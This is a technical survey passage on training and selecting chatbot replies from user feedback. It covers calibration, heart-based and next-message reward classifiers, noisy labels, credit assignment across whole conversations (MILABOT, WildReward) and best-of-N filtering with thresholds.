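Changing the mixture of training examples can make calibration much worse while barely affecting AUROC. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) trained decision-tree models on five public datasets, with and without discarding enough examples of the more common class to make the two classes equal in size. Discarding them raised the average ECE from 0.052 to 0.186 but lowered AUROC only from 0.850 to 0.839, so a developer tracking only AUROC would hardly have noticed the problem. The effect may be larger or smaller in language models, but the shift in the base rate affects them too.

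The correction formula undoes the change in class proportions, but as Phelps and colleagues point out, it doesn't correct the classifier's own errors. It also relies on the positive examples being real. When Liu balanced the classes by generating artificial positives from blends of real ones, the formula left ECE roughly where it was, at 0.096 compared with 0.090. A chatbot developer who adds paraphrases to the liked replies probably runs a similar risk.

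The alternative is to recalibrate on messages that the classifier did not train on and that have the natural share of likes. One method, Platt scaling, converts scores into observed frequencies by fitting a curve with two adjustable numbers. Phelps and colleagues prove that the traditional version, which takes the output probability $\gamma$ as its input, can't properly correct even a classifier that fits its altered training set perfectly. A version that takes $u$ can, because the right correction then only adds a constant. When Liu used a more flexible curve on the models with artificial positives, ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.026.

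### How well P[Love] works

Han and colleagues built P[Love] from the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They tested it on 5,000 conversations that took place after the last training example, so that training on the same period could not inflate the results. Its AUROC was 0.85. The correlation between its scores and reply length was only 0.10, so high scores did not simply reflect long replies.

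An AUROC of 0.85 is good for such a noisy signal, but the two messages in each comparison generally come from different conversations. Hearts are common in companionship chats, so a classifier could rank many pairs correctly by recognising the kind of conversation, without assessing the reply. Nie and colleagues found this shortcut in their own classifiers of user signals. The balance of positive and negative labels differed greatly between, for example, romantic role-play and image requests, which the classifiers could exploit. The classifiers also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns.

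A chatbot developer needs the classifier to compare replies within one conversation. Han and colleagues tested whether separate yes/no labels can train it to do this. They started with a public dataset in which people had chosen the better of two replies, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if it was the chosen one and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better reply in a pair than one trained on pairs in the standard way. The gap shrank as the training set grew.

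This result counts against the view in *WildReward* that a yes/no classifier fails to capture how replies rank and can't serve as a reward model. But the result is probably too favourable to P[Love]. Because the reply kept in the dataset was chosen at random, the classifier couldn't predict the label from the conversation alone and had to learn from the reply, whereas with real hearts the conversation is a strong predictor of the label.

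P[Love] did better at predicting the effect of replacing one chatbot with another. Han and colleagues generated replies to the same 10,000 prompts with each of ten versions of Meta's chatbot and averaged each version's scores. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts when users tried the versions in A/B tests. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.99, but even a correlation of 0.80 would make the classifier useful for spotting a bad release. None of the ten versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the score could be less reliable for the chatbots that Han and colleagues later trained with P[Love].

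A high correlation doesn't require calibrated scores, since multiplying every score by 20 wouldn't change the correlation. In a later experiment, the baseline chatbot had an average score of 0.022, about 22 times the live rate of hearts. Uncorrected scores would produce such a gap, although the test prompts may also have differed from ordinary traffic. Han and colleagues report that the calibration curves looked reasonable, which could be true for the training mixture.

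P[Love] gave low scores to appropriate refusals, and this proved hard to prevent. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of the training data with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally, and they left the problem to a separate reward model for safety.

P[Love] was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so a kindly worded message that gave the wrong dose of medicine could score well. Users gave hearts to answers they believed were correct, but the replies with the highest scores tended to be warm and emotional, and were often farewells. Han and colleagues concluded that the classifier was likely to be useful only for tone and style.

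### Noisy labels

Some labels are wrong because the user clicked carelessly, and others because people disagree. Suppose each label has the same chance $e$ of being reversed. The ideal output then moves from $a$ to

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

If $e$ is 0.2, a reply that 90% of raters approve of should score 0.74, and one that 60% approve of should score 0.56. The scores move closer to 0.5 but stay in the same order. Random errors therefore make a classifier less confident, and it needs more examples, but with enough data it can still rank replies correctly.

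Errors in the test set are more misleading. The same formula gives the measured accuracy of a classifier whose real accuracy is $a$. If 30% of the test labels are wrong, a classifier that is right 70% of the time appears to be 58% accurate, and one that is right 80% of the time appears to be 62% accurate, so a ten-point improvement looks like four points.

An experiment by Nie and colleagues illustrates both effects. They took pairs of replies from real traffic and had three annotators independently choose the more engaging reply in each pair. They trained models on three versions of the data: only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, every annotator's choice, including contradictory ones, and one randomly selected choice per pair. One type of model scored each reply separately, and the other compared the two directly. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model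 agreed with the annotators.

| Training data | Separate scores, tested on one random choice | Separate scores, tested on unanimous pairs | Direct comparison, tested on one random choice | Direct comparison, tested on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.0 | 66.8 | 59.1 | 67.1 |
| Unanimous pairs | 59.0 | 70.9 | 60.6 | 72.9 |
| Every choice | 58.9 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 72.1 |
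| One random choice | 60.2 | 71.0 | 60.7 | 72.5 |

Training seems to have achieved almost nothing when the models were tested against a single annotator's choices, but it added four to six percentage points on pairs where the annotators were unanimous. Which labels the models learned from made little difference, and one choice per pair worked about as well as three. A developer with a limited budget should probably collect one rating each for many training messages and save the repeated ratings for the test set.

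The experiment was about which reply was more engaging, not which was appropriate, and Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. Unanimous pairs are also likely to be easier, so a model that does well on them may still fail on pairs where raters disagree.

More data doesn't correct systematic errors, such as users' complaints about correct refusals. Nie and colleagues describe another such error, in which users often gave no thumbs-up to a chatbot's clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed. The resulting classifier scored wordy answers higher than clarifying questions, even though the question may have made the answer good.

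### Learning from the user's next message

A user's next message is often more informative than a click. A reply such as "I asked about my brother, not my father" shows what was wrong, and it doesn't depend on the user noticing a rating button. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that using real users' criticism to revise replies raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. Their automated check was unreliable on real conversations, but gains this large suggest that the criticism contained something the models had missed.

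Many users' next messages don't judge the chatbot's previous reply. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for adapting a chatbot to each user from past conversations, treats follow-ups as indirect evidence of satisfaction, but notes that a follow-up may advance the task rather than correct the reply. Someone who asks for a packing list after receiving an itinerary may be happy with the itinerary or may have given up on it.

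*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes an early classifier of this kind, part of a "self-feeding chatbot" designed to learn from its own conversations. Crowdworkers chatted with the chatbot and rated each of its replies from 1 to 5 as they wrote their next message. Hancock and colleagues converted ratings of 1 to the label "dissatisfied" and ratings of 3 to 5 to "satisfied", and discarded the 2s to separate the groups more clearly. The classifier's input was the chatbot's reply together with the worker's response to it.

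They measured the classifier's success with the F1 score, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged cases that are real) with recall $R$ (the share of real cases that get flagged). The classifier scored 0.84 with 1,000 training examples and 0.90 with 40,000. A handwritten list of phrases like "what do you mean" scored only 0.42 because it missed 73% of the real cases, though it was usually right when it flagged something. Flagging replies the chatbot was uncertain about scored at most 0.56, and reached that score only by flagging nearly everything.

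These are impressive results for so few examples, though discarding the 2s removed the hardest cases. The workers also wrote their responses and chose their ratings at the same time, so the responses probably matched the ratings better than they would in ordinary use.

The chatbot used the classifier to decide when to ask for help. If the predicted satisfaction fell below 0.5, it apologised and asked what it should have said. If the user seemed satisfied, Hancock and colleagues kept the user's own message as an example of good conversation. Training on 60,000 examples of each kind made the chatbot better at picking the right reply from 20 candidates. Its accuracy rose from 30.3% to 39.7% when it had started with 20,000 human conversation examples, and from 44.7% to 46.3% when it had started with 131,000.

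Hancock and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify the chatbot's best replies by separating ratings of 5 from ratings of 1 to 3. Even with more than 34,000 examples, its precision never exceeded 70% at any setting that found at least a tenth of the best replies. They explain that complaints resemble one another, since most express confusion or ask for clarification, whereas responses to excellent replies look like normal conversation. A classifier that uses the user's next message may therefore be much better at detecting bad replies than tactful ones.

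Such a classifier can't score replies while the chatbot is choosing one, because the user's next message doesn't exist yet. *WildReward* avoids this problem by using two models. A large language model labels replies in the WildChat collection based on the user's next message. A smaller reward model then learns to predict those labels from the conversation and reply alone, so it can score a reply before the user responds.

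The labelling model sorted replies into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Because clear praise was scarce, the researchers relabelled some neutral cases as positive if the user had expressed approval within two turns while discussing a similar subject. This added about 12,300 positive examples. They then discarded the remaining neutral cases, which left 186,000 examples at four levels. The reward model's scores therefore predict what people say when they react, rather than how an average reader feels.

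The reward model estimates three probabilities, namely that the level $\ell$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3. It learns each of them with a binary cross-entropy loss, and its score is

$$R = 1 + P(\ell>1) + P(\ell>2) + P(\ell>3)$$

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 2.8, which is the expected level. This method preserves the difference between a mild complaint and an angry one without assuming that the levels are equally spaced.

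The larger version, with eight billion parameters, did well on tests that reward correctness over style. On the hardest part of the RM-Bench benchmark, it chose the better reply 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. But on RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0%, while the best conventional model scored 95.1%. Its strength on correctness sets it apart from P[Love]. The two systems differ in many ways, but a likely reason is that people who write a complaint often name the error, while a heart shows little more than that the user was pleased.

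*WildReward* also reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.76%, against 8.81% for a conventional model. The researchers measured this on choices between two replies, after fitting a Platt curve to half of the test data. The result shows that a large gap between two scores is a good sign that the higher-scoring reply is better, but not that any single score matches users' satisfaction. In a separate test on 948 real conversations, which comes closer to measuring satisfaction, the reward model had a clearly higher AUROC than models trained on pairs, whose scores are not designed for comparing replies to different prompts. However, the reward model had an advantage because the test labels came from the same labelling process as its training data.

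The researchers used the labelling model to find complaints about justified refusals, and corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. On prompts that called for a refusal, the four-billion-parameter version preferred the refusal 28.5% of the time without the corrections and 90.4% with them. But on harmless prompts, where the helpful answer was the right choice, the corrections lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0%. Evidently a few hundred labels can greatly shift the classifier's preference for or against refusals, so a developer who corrects one kind of error has to test for the opposite one.

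Some of the labels in *WildReward* don't come from users. When a user's message was unclear, the instructions allowed the labelling model to assess the reply itself and mark it as good or bad. This produces more labels, but it replaces the user's judgement with that of a general-purpose language model.

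## Rating whole conversations and dividing the credit

A chatbot can do badly in a conversation even when each of its messages looks fine by itself. Suppose the user whose father is in hospital writes ten messages over an evening, and the chatbot answers each with some version of "I'm so sorry. Do you want to talk about it?" A rater who saw only one of those replies would probably approve of it, but the user would have stopped approving by the sixth.

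Occasional failures also affect many conversations. If each message has a 95% chance of being appropriate, and failures are independent, about 40% of ten-message conversations ($1 - 0.95^{10}$) contain at least one inappropriate message, which could be enough to upset the user.

A conversation-level rating can reflect both problems, because the person who gives it took part in the whole conversation. But training makes particular messages more or less likely, so the developer has to decide how much each message contributed to the rating. Researchers call this credit assignment.

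### Equal shares

The simplest solution is to divide the rating equally. If the user rates the conversation $R$ and the chatbot sent $T$ messages, each message gets $R/T$.

Suppose a chatbot sends ten messages to someone arranging a hospital visit. Nine sort out trains, parking and visiting hours, and one is a joke about hospital food that upsets the user, who rates the conversation 2 instead of 5. Dividing the rating equally gives each message 0.2. A rating of 5 would have given each 0.5, so the nine good messages lose 60% of their credit because of the joke. An accurate division would give them 0.5 each and the joke −2.5, which also adds up to 2.

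Equal shares can still work, though they may require many conversations, because jokes of this kind will turn up mostly in conversations with low ratings, while train times will turn up in conversations with both high and low ratings. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of the systems described below. If a kind of message lowers ratings by half a point, a developer needs about 140 conversations with it and 140 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If it lowers ratings by a tenth of a point, the developer needs about 3,500 of each.

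### How MILABOT used both kinds of rating

MILABOT, the 2017 system that Serban and colleagues built for Amazon's Alexa competition, is a useful test of these ideas because the team had both message-level labels from crowdworkers and conversation-level ratings from users. In MILABOT, 22 programs each proposed a reply. They included Alicebot, an old chatbot that fills in templates, and neural networks that retrieved comments by readers of Reddit and the *Washington Post*. A few questions, such as what the chatbot was called, had fixed answers. For everything else, a small neural network scored the proposals and MILABOT spoke the one with the highest score. The team tried several ways of training this scoring network.

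The first used only the crowdworkers' 199,678 appropriateness labels. The network estimated the probability that a reply would get each label from 1 to 5, and the reply's score was the average of those labels, weighted by their probabilities. On labels it hadn't trained on, the correlation between its scores and the labels was 0.40. Crowdworkers had rated about 8% of the replies it chose as excellent, more than double the share for simple rules, but they had rated about 46% as poor or very poor.

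When Serban and colleagues read the labels, they noticed that crowdworkers often overrated generic replies that would suit almost any topic. Such a reply may be acceptable once, but it is likely to harm a conversation if the chatbot keeps using it. The crowdworkers were unlikely to notice this repetition because they saw at most the last four utterances. The team therefore lowered some labels by hand. They changed every 5 to a 4 for four programs that mostly produced generic replies, and took one point off replies made up entirely of very common words. This was reasonable, but it penalised a generic reply by the same amount whether it was the first in the conversation or the fifth.

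The second approach was to predict the users' ratings. The team labelled every message in 4,340 rated conversations with the full rating of its conversation. A simple statistical model predicted that rating from 23 facts about the message and its context, such as the reply's length, its predicted appropriateness and whether the user seemed confused. On the 1,085 conversations set aside for testing, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.19 with the real ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The average squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for guessing the mean every time.

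That is barely better than guessing. Serban and colleagues blame the small dataset and the many things that affect a rating besides the replies. A single misunderstanding at the end could ruin the score of an otherwise excellent conversation. Speech recognition errors frustrated people, and ratings probably also depended on the user's mood, age and expectations of the chatbot. The data also excludes people who skipped the rating, who were probably less satisfied.

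The third approach skipped the predictor and trained on the ratings themselves, using equal shares with one exception. If the user's next message was negative, such as an angry comment, the team assumed that the chatbot's message had been highly inappropriate and gave it nothing:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the user's next message is negative}\\ R/T & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_t$ is the credit for message $t$. In the hospital example, an upset reply to the joke would reduce the joke's credit from 0.2 to 0, while the nine good messages would keep 0.2 each. This puts the joke below the others, but the good messages still get less credit than they would have without the joke. The rule also misses users who are annoyed but polite, and it penalizes the latest message for anger that may have been building for several turns.

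Training then increased the probability of each reply in proportion to its credit. Because the lowest possible rating was 1, most replies in even a terrible conversation received a little positive credit, and bad replies became rarer only because good ones received more. The recorded replies came from earlier versions of MILABOT, so the team weighted each one by how much more likely the new version was to choose it than the old one. A reply with a probability of 0.3 in the old version and 0.6 in the new one had a weight of 2.

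### Bias, variance and simulated conversations

Serban and colleagues explain the choice between the two kinds of rating in terms of bias and variance. Variance is how much the result depends on which examples happened to be in the training data. Bias is the error that remains however much data the team collects, because the training target differs from what they want. The crowdworkers' labels had low variance because there were so many of them, but substantial bias, since approving of one reply isn't the same as being satisfied with a conversation. The users' ratings had low bias because they were what the team wanted to raise. But they had high variance, because there were only a few thousand of them and they were affected by users' moods and microphones. Training on the predictor's output fell somewhere in between.

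Conversation-level ratings should therefore become more useful as a chatbot gains users, while a small service may have to rely on message-level labels.

The team compromised by training the scoring network in simulated conversations. Each simulation started from a recorded MILABOT conversation, cut off after one of the user's messages. The scoring network chose a reply, and the classifier trained on crowdworkers' labels estimated how appropriate the reply was. The network received between −2 points for "very poor" and +2 for "excellent". Another model then predicted what kind of message the user would send next. There were 60 kinds, defined by the message's purpose (a question or a goodbye, for example), its mood, and whether it contained anything besides very common words. The simulation then jumped to a different recorded conversation in which the user had just sent a message of that kind,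 and the process repeated.

This avoided the difficulty of writing realistic messages for an imaginary user. A reply's credit was its own points plus a reduced share of the points that came later, so a reply that tended to cause confusion lost credit even if it looked appropriate by itself. But the reduction was steep. The largest factor the team tried was 0.5 per step, so points from two replies later counted for at most a quarter of their value. This training relied on the crowdworkers' judgements and on how users had replied, not on the users' ratings.

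### The A/B tests

The team ran three A/B tests with Alexa users in July and August 2017, discarding ratings from people who had used MILABOT before. The first test compared five trained versions with a hand-written rule, which took an answer from Amazon's question-answering service if there was one and otherwise used Alicebot. All five started from the network trained on appropriateness labels, and four were then trained further. The table shows the average user rating out of 5, with 95% confidence intervals.

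| Training | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (hand-written rule) | 2.86 ± 0.22 | | |
| Appropriateness labels only | 2.80 ± 0.21 | | |
| Imitating the rating predictor | 2.74 ± 0.21 | | |
| Rating predictor, with zero after negative replies | 2.84 ± 0.23 | | |
| Users' ratings in equal shares, with zero after negative replies | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 3.06 ± 0.12 | 3.03 ± 0.18 |
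| Simulated conversations | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 3.06 ± 0.17 |

Judged by crowdworkers' appropriateness labels, the network trained on those labels chose much better replies than the hand-written rule, averaging 2.63 against 2.25. But users rated its conversations 2.80 and the rule's 2.86. That difference is well within the margin of error, so training on the labels may have slightly helped or slightly harmed the conversations, but it didn't clearly improve them as it had the single replies.

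Only the version trained in simulation did clearly better in the first test, and even this evidence is weaker than it looks. Serban and colleagues used a one-sided significance test, which checks only for an improvement. In a two-sided test, calculated from the published intervals, the version's 0.29 lead over the hand-written rule would fall just short of the usual threshold. A difference of this size could also have little to do with the quality of replies. For the two best versions, conversations that MILABOT opened with a question about animals, food or films averaged 3.17, while those it opened with news or politics averaged 2.91. That gap of 0.26 is nearly as large as the lead over the rule.

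In the second test, which had about 600 users for each version, the version trained on users' ratings scored higher instead, 3.06 to 2.92. The simulation-trained version led again in the third test, but only by 0.03. Neither difference was statistically significant. Combining all three tests, with more weight on the more precise ones, puts the two versions within about 0.01 points of each other, with a margin of error of 0.13. *The Bottleneck Simulator* (2018), a later paper on the simulation method, says the method performed best in the first and third tests, which is true of the averages but overstates the third result.

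The hand-written rule was only in the first test, so the evidence that simulation beats it comes from about 200 users for each version. The two versions kept for the later tests scored higher there than the rule had in the first, but the mix of users had changed by then.

Serban and colleagues suggest that this change explains the reversal. The simulation-trained version took more risks, choosing specific replies that could engage people or derail the conversation, while the version trained on users' ratings tended to choose Alicebot's safe, generic ones. Children on their summer holidays might have enjoyed the riskier style more than the adults who made up most of the later users. This is plausible, but chance is a simpler explanation. The team didn't know its users' ages, and the third test took place entirely after schools had started to reopen, when, by that account, the riskier version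 should have done worse.

### Predicting the rating of a whole conversation

Better language models have made conversation ratings somewhat easier to predict. The TWIZ team from NOVA University of Lisbon built an Alexa assistant that guides people through recipes and household repairs. *TWIZ-v2* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2023) reports that fewer than 5% of its conversations received a rating, so a program that could estimate the missing ratings would help the team decide which conversations to examine.

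Ferreira, Semedo and Magalhães (2023), in *Rating Prediction in Conversational Task Assistants with Behavioral and Conversational-Flow Features*, trained such a program on 1,681 rated conversations. It used the entire transcript and 70 facts about the conversation, such as how many recipe steps the user had heard and how often the assistant had failed to understand. It only had to distinguish ratings of 4 and 5 from ratings of 1 to 3, and it was right 69.6% of the time. Always guessing "4 or 5" would have been right for 92 of the 169 test conversations, or 54%. The program therefore did better than a constant guess, though with such a small test set the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way.

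The program normally dropped the beginning of any transcript that was too long for it. Dropping the end instead reduced accuracy to 63.9%, which suggests that the last few messages influence a rating more than the first few. If so, dividing the credit equally would give early messages too much and late ones too little. But accuracy may have fallen partly because the end of a transcript shows whether the user finished the recipe.

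Ferreira and colleagues also examined the program's 50 mistakes. In 12 of them, the user gave a low rating although the assistant had handled every request correctly. In another seven, the user gave a high rating to a conversation that had achieved nothing. So in 19 of the 50 cases the rating didn't seem to match the conversation, and even a careful reader couldn't have predicted it. A program that fills in missing ratings also doesn't solve credit assignment, because it still produces only one number for the whole conversation.

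### Letting a language model divide the rating

A language model can read a transcript and suggest which messages mattered. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) tested this on 1,656 recorded video calls between people, each with a rating of how positive one participant had felt. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3-mini the transcript and the rating, and asked it to split the rating among the other person's utterances. Shares could be negative or zero but had to add up to the rating. The calls averaged 159 turns, so an equal split would have been nearly meaningless. In a second version, o3-mini also received written descriptions of the listener's face and voice. The researchers trained a small reward model to predict the shares from the text alone and used it to fine-tune a Llama 2 chatbot.

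The reward model's predictions for a conversation added up to nearly its true rating. The average squared error of these totals was about 25, compared with 394 for a method based on equal shares and 172 for the best of the older mathematical methods. But this is weak evidence that the individual shares are right, since dividing the true rating equally would also produce shares that add up to it exactly.

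A more direct test compared utterances that drew a positive facial expression from the listener with those that didn't. The reward model that learned from transcripts alone gave the two groups practically the same credit, with a difference of −0.001. Adding the descriptions of face and voice when dividing the credit raised the difference to 0.012, still far below the 0.087 reported for humans. This test has its own flaws, since people don't smile at everything they appreciate, but it gives little reason to trust a division based only on text, which is all that most chatbots have.

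The chatbots themselves did improve. Crowdworkers compared replies from several versions and picked the one they would rather talk to again. They picked the original chatbot in 16% of cases, the version based on text in 20%, and the version that also used faces and voices in 21%. An older method with hand-designed rules for interpreting facial expressions did slightly better, at 23%. A chatbot fine-tuned with one of the older mathematical methods, which used the overall rating alone, got 2%. Dividing a rating badly can apparently be much worse than not training on it, though the researchers trained each version only once.

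### Using the user's reaction as credit

In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a more careful version of MILABOT's rule about negative replies to train customer-service chatbots that can look up and change records. At the end of each conversation, an automatic check gave a reward $R$ of 1 if the chatbot had completed the task and 0 if it had not. The usual training method has the chatbot attempt the same task several times and gives every message in an attempt the same credit, based on how that attempt compares with the others.

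Zhao and colleagues added a second term for the user's next message. The reaction $f$ is +1 if the user confirms something, supplies information the chatbot asked for, or ends the conversation. It is −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes their mind, and 0 if the response is vague. The credit for a message is

$$A = \frac{R-\mu_R}{\sigma_R} + \lambda\,\frac{f-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

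where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward across the attempts, $\mu_f$ and $\sigma_f$ are the same for reactions at that point in the conversation, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

Suppose two of four attempts succeed, so the first term is +1 for those two and −1 for the failures. At the third exchange, the user objects in one of the successful attempts and confirms in the other three. The objection contributes −0.87 and each confirmation +0.29. The message that drew the objection therefore gets 0.13, and the corresponding message in the other successful attempt gets 1.29. The chatbot still gets some credit for the first message because the conversation succeeded, but much less than if the user had been happy with it.

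Across nine sets of tasks, this raised the success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion. The largest gains were in telecommunications support, where users have to change settings on their own phones and report what happened, so their next message often shows whether the instruction worked. The success rate fell on some retail tasks.

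Two control experiments with the smaller model suggest that the content of the reactions explains the improvement. In a single training run, the method scored 39.4%, compared with 34.7% without reactions. The score fell to 33.9% when Zhao and colleagues matched each reaction to the wrong exchange, and to 32.7% when they made the reactions random.

However, the users were simulated by a language model, which also supplied a hidden label for the purpose of each message. A developer with real users would need a classifier to infer that purpose, and the classifier would make mistakes. The rule also treats every challenge as a bad sign. Users often object when a chatbot correctly refuses a request, so this method could discourage appropriate refusals, as hearts do. In the experiment, the check on task completion reduced this risk somewhat, but there is no equivalent check for a condolence.

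### Combining message-level and conversation-level rewards

Several other recent methods reward both individual messages and the whole conversation, the compromise Serban and colleagues were looking for. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) rewards the conversation according to a simulated user's satisfaction at the end, and has a model score each message against written principles on things like empathy and company rules. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) trains sales chatbots and scores their messages with fixed rules instead. One rule penalises repetition, which MILABOT's crowdworkers couldn't see. *EIBench* (2026) trains chatbots to help people manage their emotions, and rewards each reply according to how it changes a simulated user's emotional state.

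A message may also help only later in the conversation, as a good question often does. The most direct way to measure this would be to try several replies at the same point and see how each conversation turns out, but with four possible replies at each of ten turns, there are more than a million conversations to run. *MICA* (2026), a method for emotional-support chatbots, avoids this by combining a reply's immediate reward with the total of the rewards that followed it in the same conversation. *UserRL* (2025) includes a similar option that discounts later rewards, much as MILABOT's simulations did.

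*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes a method for tutoring and recommendation chatbots called ITPO, which infers credit for messages from the final outcome without training a separate reward model. According to the survey, ITPO performs about as well as models trained specifically to judge each turn and needs much less computation.

These methods are far better than dividing the credit equally, but their results are hard to apply to appropriateness because they come from simulated users. A simulated user reports its emotional state after every message and never leaves halfway through for reasons unrelated to the conversation. Real users could provide a more convincing test by rating a few individual messages as well as the whole conversation, so that developers could check whether the calculated shares agreed with the ratings. The *Personalized Turn-Level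 User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to such a test by using feedback on individual replies from the people who had the conversations.

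## Choosing among candidate replies with the score

Developers can use the classifier's score to choose among several candidate replies instead of fine-tuning the chatbot. The system discards any candidate that scores below a threshold and sends the one with the highest score. Suppose a user waiting for a biopsy result asks for a distraction, and the chatbot writes four candidates, with scores in parentheses: a survival statistic (0.15), an expression of sympathy (0.60), a short story (0.80) and a word game (0.90). With a threshold of 0.5, the system discards the statistic and sends the word game.

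Researchers call this best-of-N selection, where N is the number of candidates. It works even with a model that the developer can't retrain. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that wants to use customer feedback to improve another company's in-car assistant.

### Setting the threshold

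Any threshold will block some appropriate replies and pass some inappropriate ones. The table shows how many of each for a hypothetical calibrated classifier that scored 10,000 replies, 9,000 of them appropriate.

| Threshold | Appropriate replies wrongly blocked | Inappropriate replies wrongly passed | Inappropriate share of replies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40 | 840 | 8.6% |
| 0.5 | 160 | 660 | 6.9% |
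| 0.7 | 460 | 460 | 5.1% |
| 0.9 | 1,660 | 160 | 2.1% |

The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let $c_p$ be the cost of passing an inappropriate reply and $c_b$ the cost of blocking an appropriate one. Sending a reply with score $s$ has an average cost of $(1-s)c_p$, and blocking it has an average cost of $s\,c_b$. Blocking is therefore better when

$$s < \frac{c_p}{c_p + c_b}$$

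If sending an inappropriate reply is as bad as blocking an appropriate one, the threshold should be 0.5, which gives the fewest mistakes in the table. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold should be 0.9.

Blocking a good reply does little harm when another good candidate is available, so a system with several candidates can use a strict threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the imaginary system blocks a quarter of all replies. If its four candidates failed independently, all four would fail only 0.4% of the time. But a difficult conversation can cause all four to fail, so the real figure would be higher. The developer needs a fallback for when every candidate fails, such as generating more candidates or sending a prewritten message.

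CHAI, whose app lets people chat with fictional characters, has published a classifier trained on more than 150,000 user ratings of whether conversations were appropriate. The classifier is 70% accurate. CHAI gives 0.67 as the baseline score, and if that is also the share of conversations that users rate as appropriate, a program that always predicted "appropriate" would be right 67% of the time.

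CHAI's two example conversations show the danger of relying on such a score alone. A scene in which an intimidating tutor scolds a late student scores 0.82, and sexual role-play set in a high school scores 0.55. A threshold of 0.5 would pass both. Raising it to 0.67 would block the second, but a fixed rule should ban sexual content involving minors regardless of how many users approve of it.

Google combined a filter with a ranking in the chatbot described in *LaMDA*. One language model both wrote the candidates and predicted how crowdworkers would rate them. The system dropped candidates whose predicted safety was below a threshold, then sent the one with the highest value of

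$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

The last two terms matter because dull replies are usually safe and sensible. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% for sensibleness. On conversations meant to provoke unsafe replies, the share of safe replies rose from 88% to 94.6%. However, Google had also fine-tuned the model on 800,000 turns of dialogue chosen with the same classifiers, so the increase can't be attributed to the filter alone.

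### How far selection changes the replies

Best-of-N selection chooses only among replies the chatbot has written. It can make any particular reply at most N times as likely, because the chatbot has N chances to write it.

The usual measure of the overall change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p(y)$ is the probability that the chatbot writes reply $y$, and $p_N(y)$ is the probability that the system sends it after selection, then

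$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y p_N(y)\,\log\frac{p_N(y)}{p(y)} \;\le\; \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The limit is 0.64 for four candidates and 1.84 for 16. These numbers are averages of a logarithm. Undoing the logarithm shows that selection makes a typical reply that the system sends at most about 1.9 times as likely as it was before with four candidates, and at most about 6.3 times with 16. Generating 16 candidates instead of four therefore still leaves the chatbot fairly close to its original behaviour, which is reassuring if that behaviour was mostly good.

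Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many researchers had treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper limit. They describe a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. With 16 candidates, the system almost always sends the better one, but its probability has only doubled, so the divergence is about 0.69 rather than the formula's 1.84. The formula is nearly exact when every possible reply is very unlikely and the candidates rarely repeat, as with long messages.

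Beirami and colleagues also show that the reply selected from $N$ candidates beats a single ordinary reply at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, as judged by the classifier's scores. This limit is 80% for four candidates and 94% for 16, so most of the possible improvement comes from the first few candidates.

### What selection costs and when it fails

Generating N candidates takes about N times as much computation as generating one, for every message. Scoring them takes less computation. Anthropic found that using a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised running costs by about 25%, and that reusing computations the main model had already performed could add much less. *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking* (2025) similarly ranks candidates with a small model that takes the chatbot's internal representations as input.

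OPPO's phone assistant Xiaobu, which has more than 150 million monthly users, currently selects among candidates and uses a small model to keep costs down. *InitGen* (2026) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters that generates five candidates together, and a system that then filters and ranks them and shows at most three. However, these candidates are questions the user might want to ask rather than replies, and a user can ignore a bad suggestion more easily than a bad answer.

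Selection doesn't help when every candidate is poor. If the chatbot has a 30% chance of writing an appropriate reply to a given message, and the candidates are independent, four candidates include at least one appropriate reply 76% of the time. If the chance is 1%, this falls to 4%. Selection may also help little if the candidates are too similar. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), a classifier was good at distinguishing a stronger model's replies from a weaker model's, but using it to choose among 16 of the weaker model's replies brought only a modest improvement. The researchers thought this was probably because the 16 replies had little variety.

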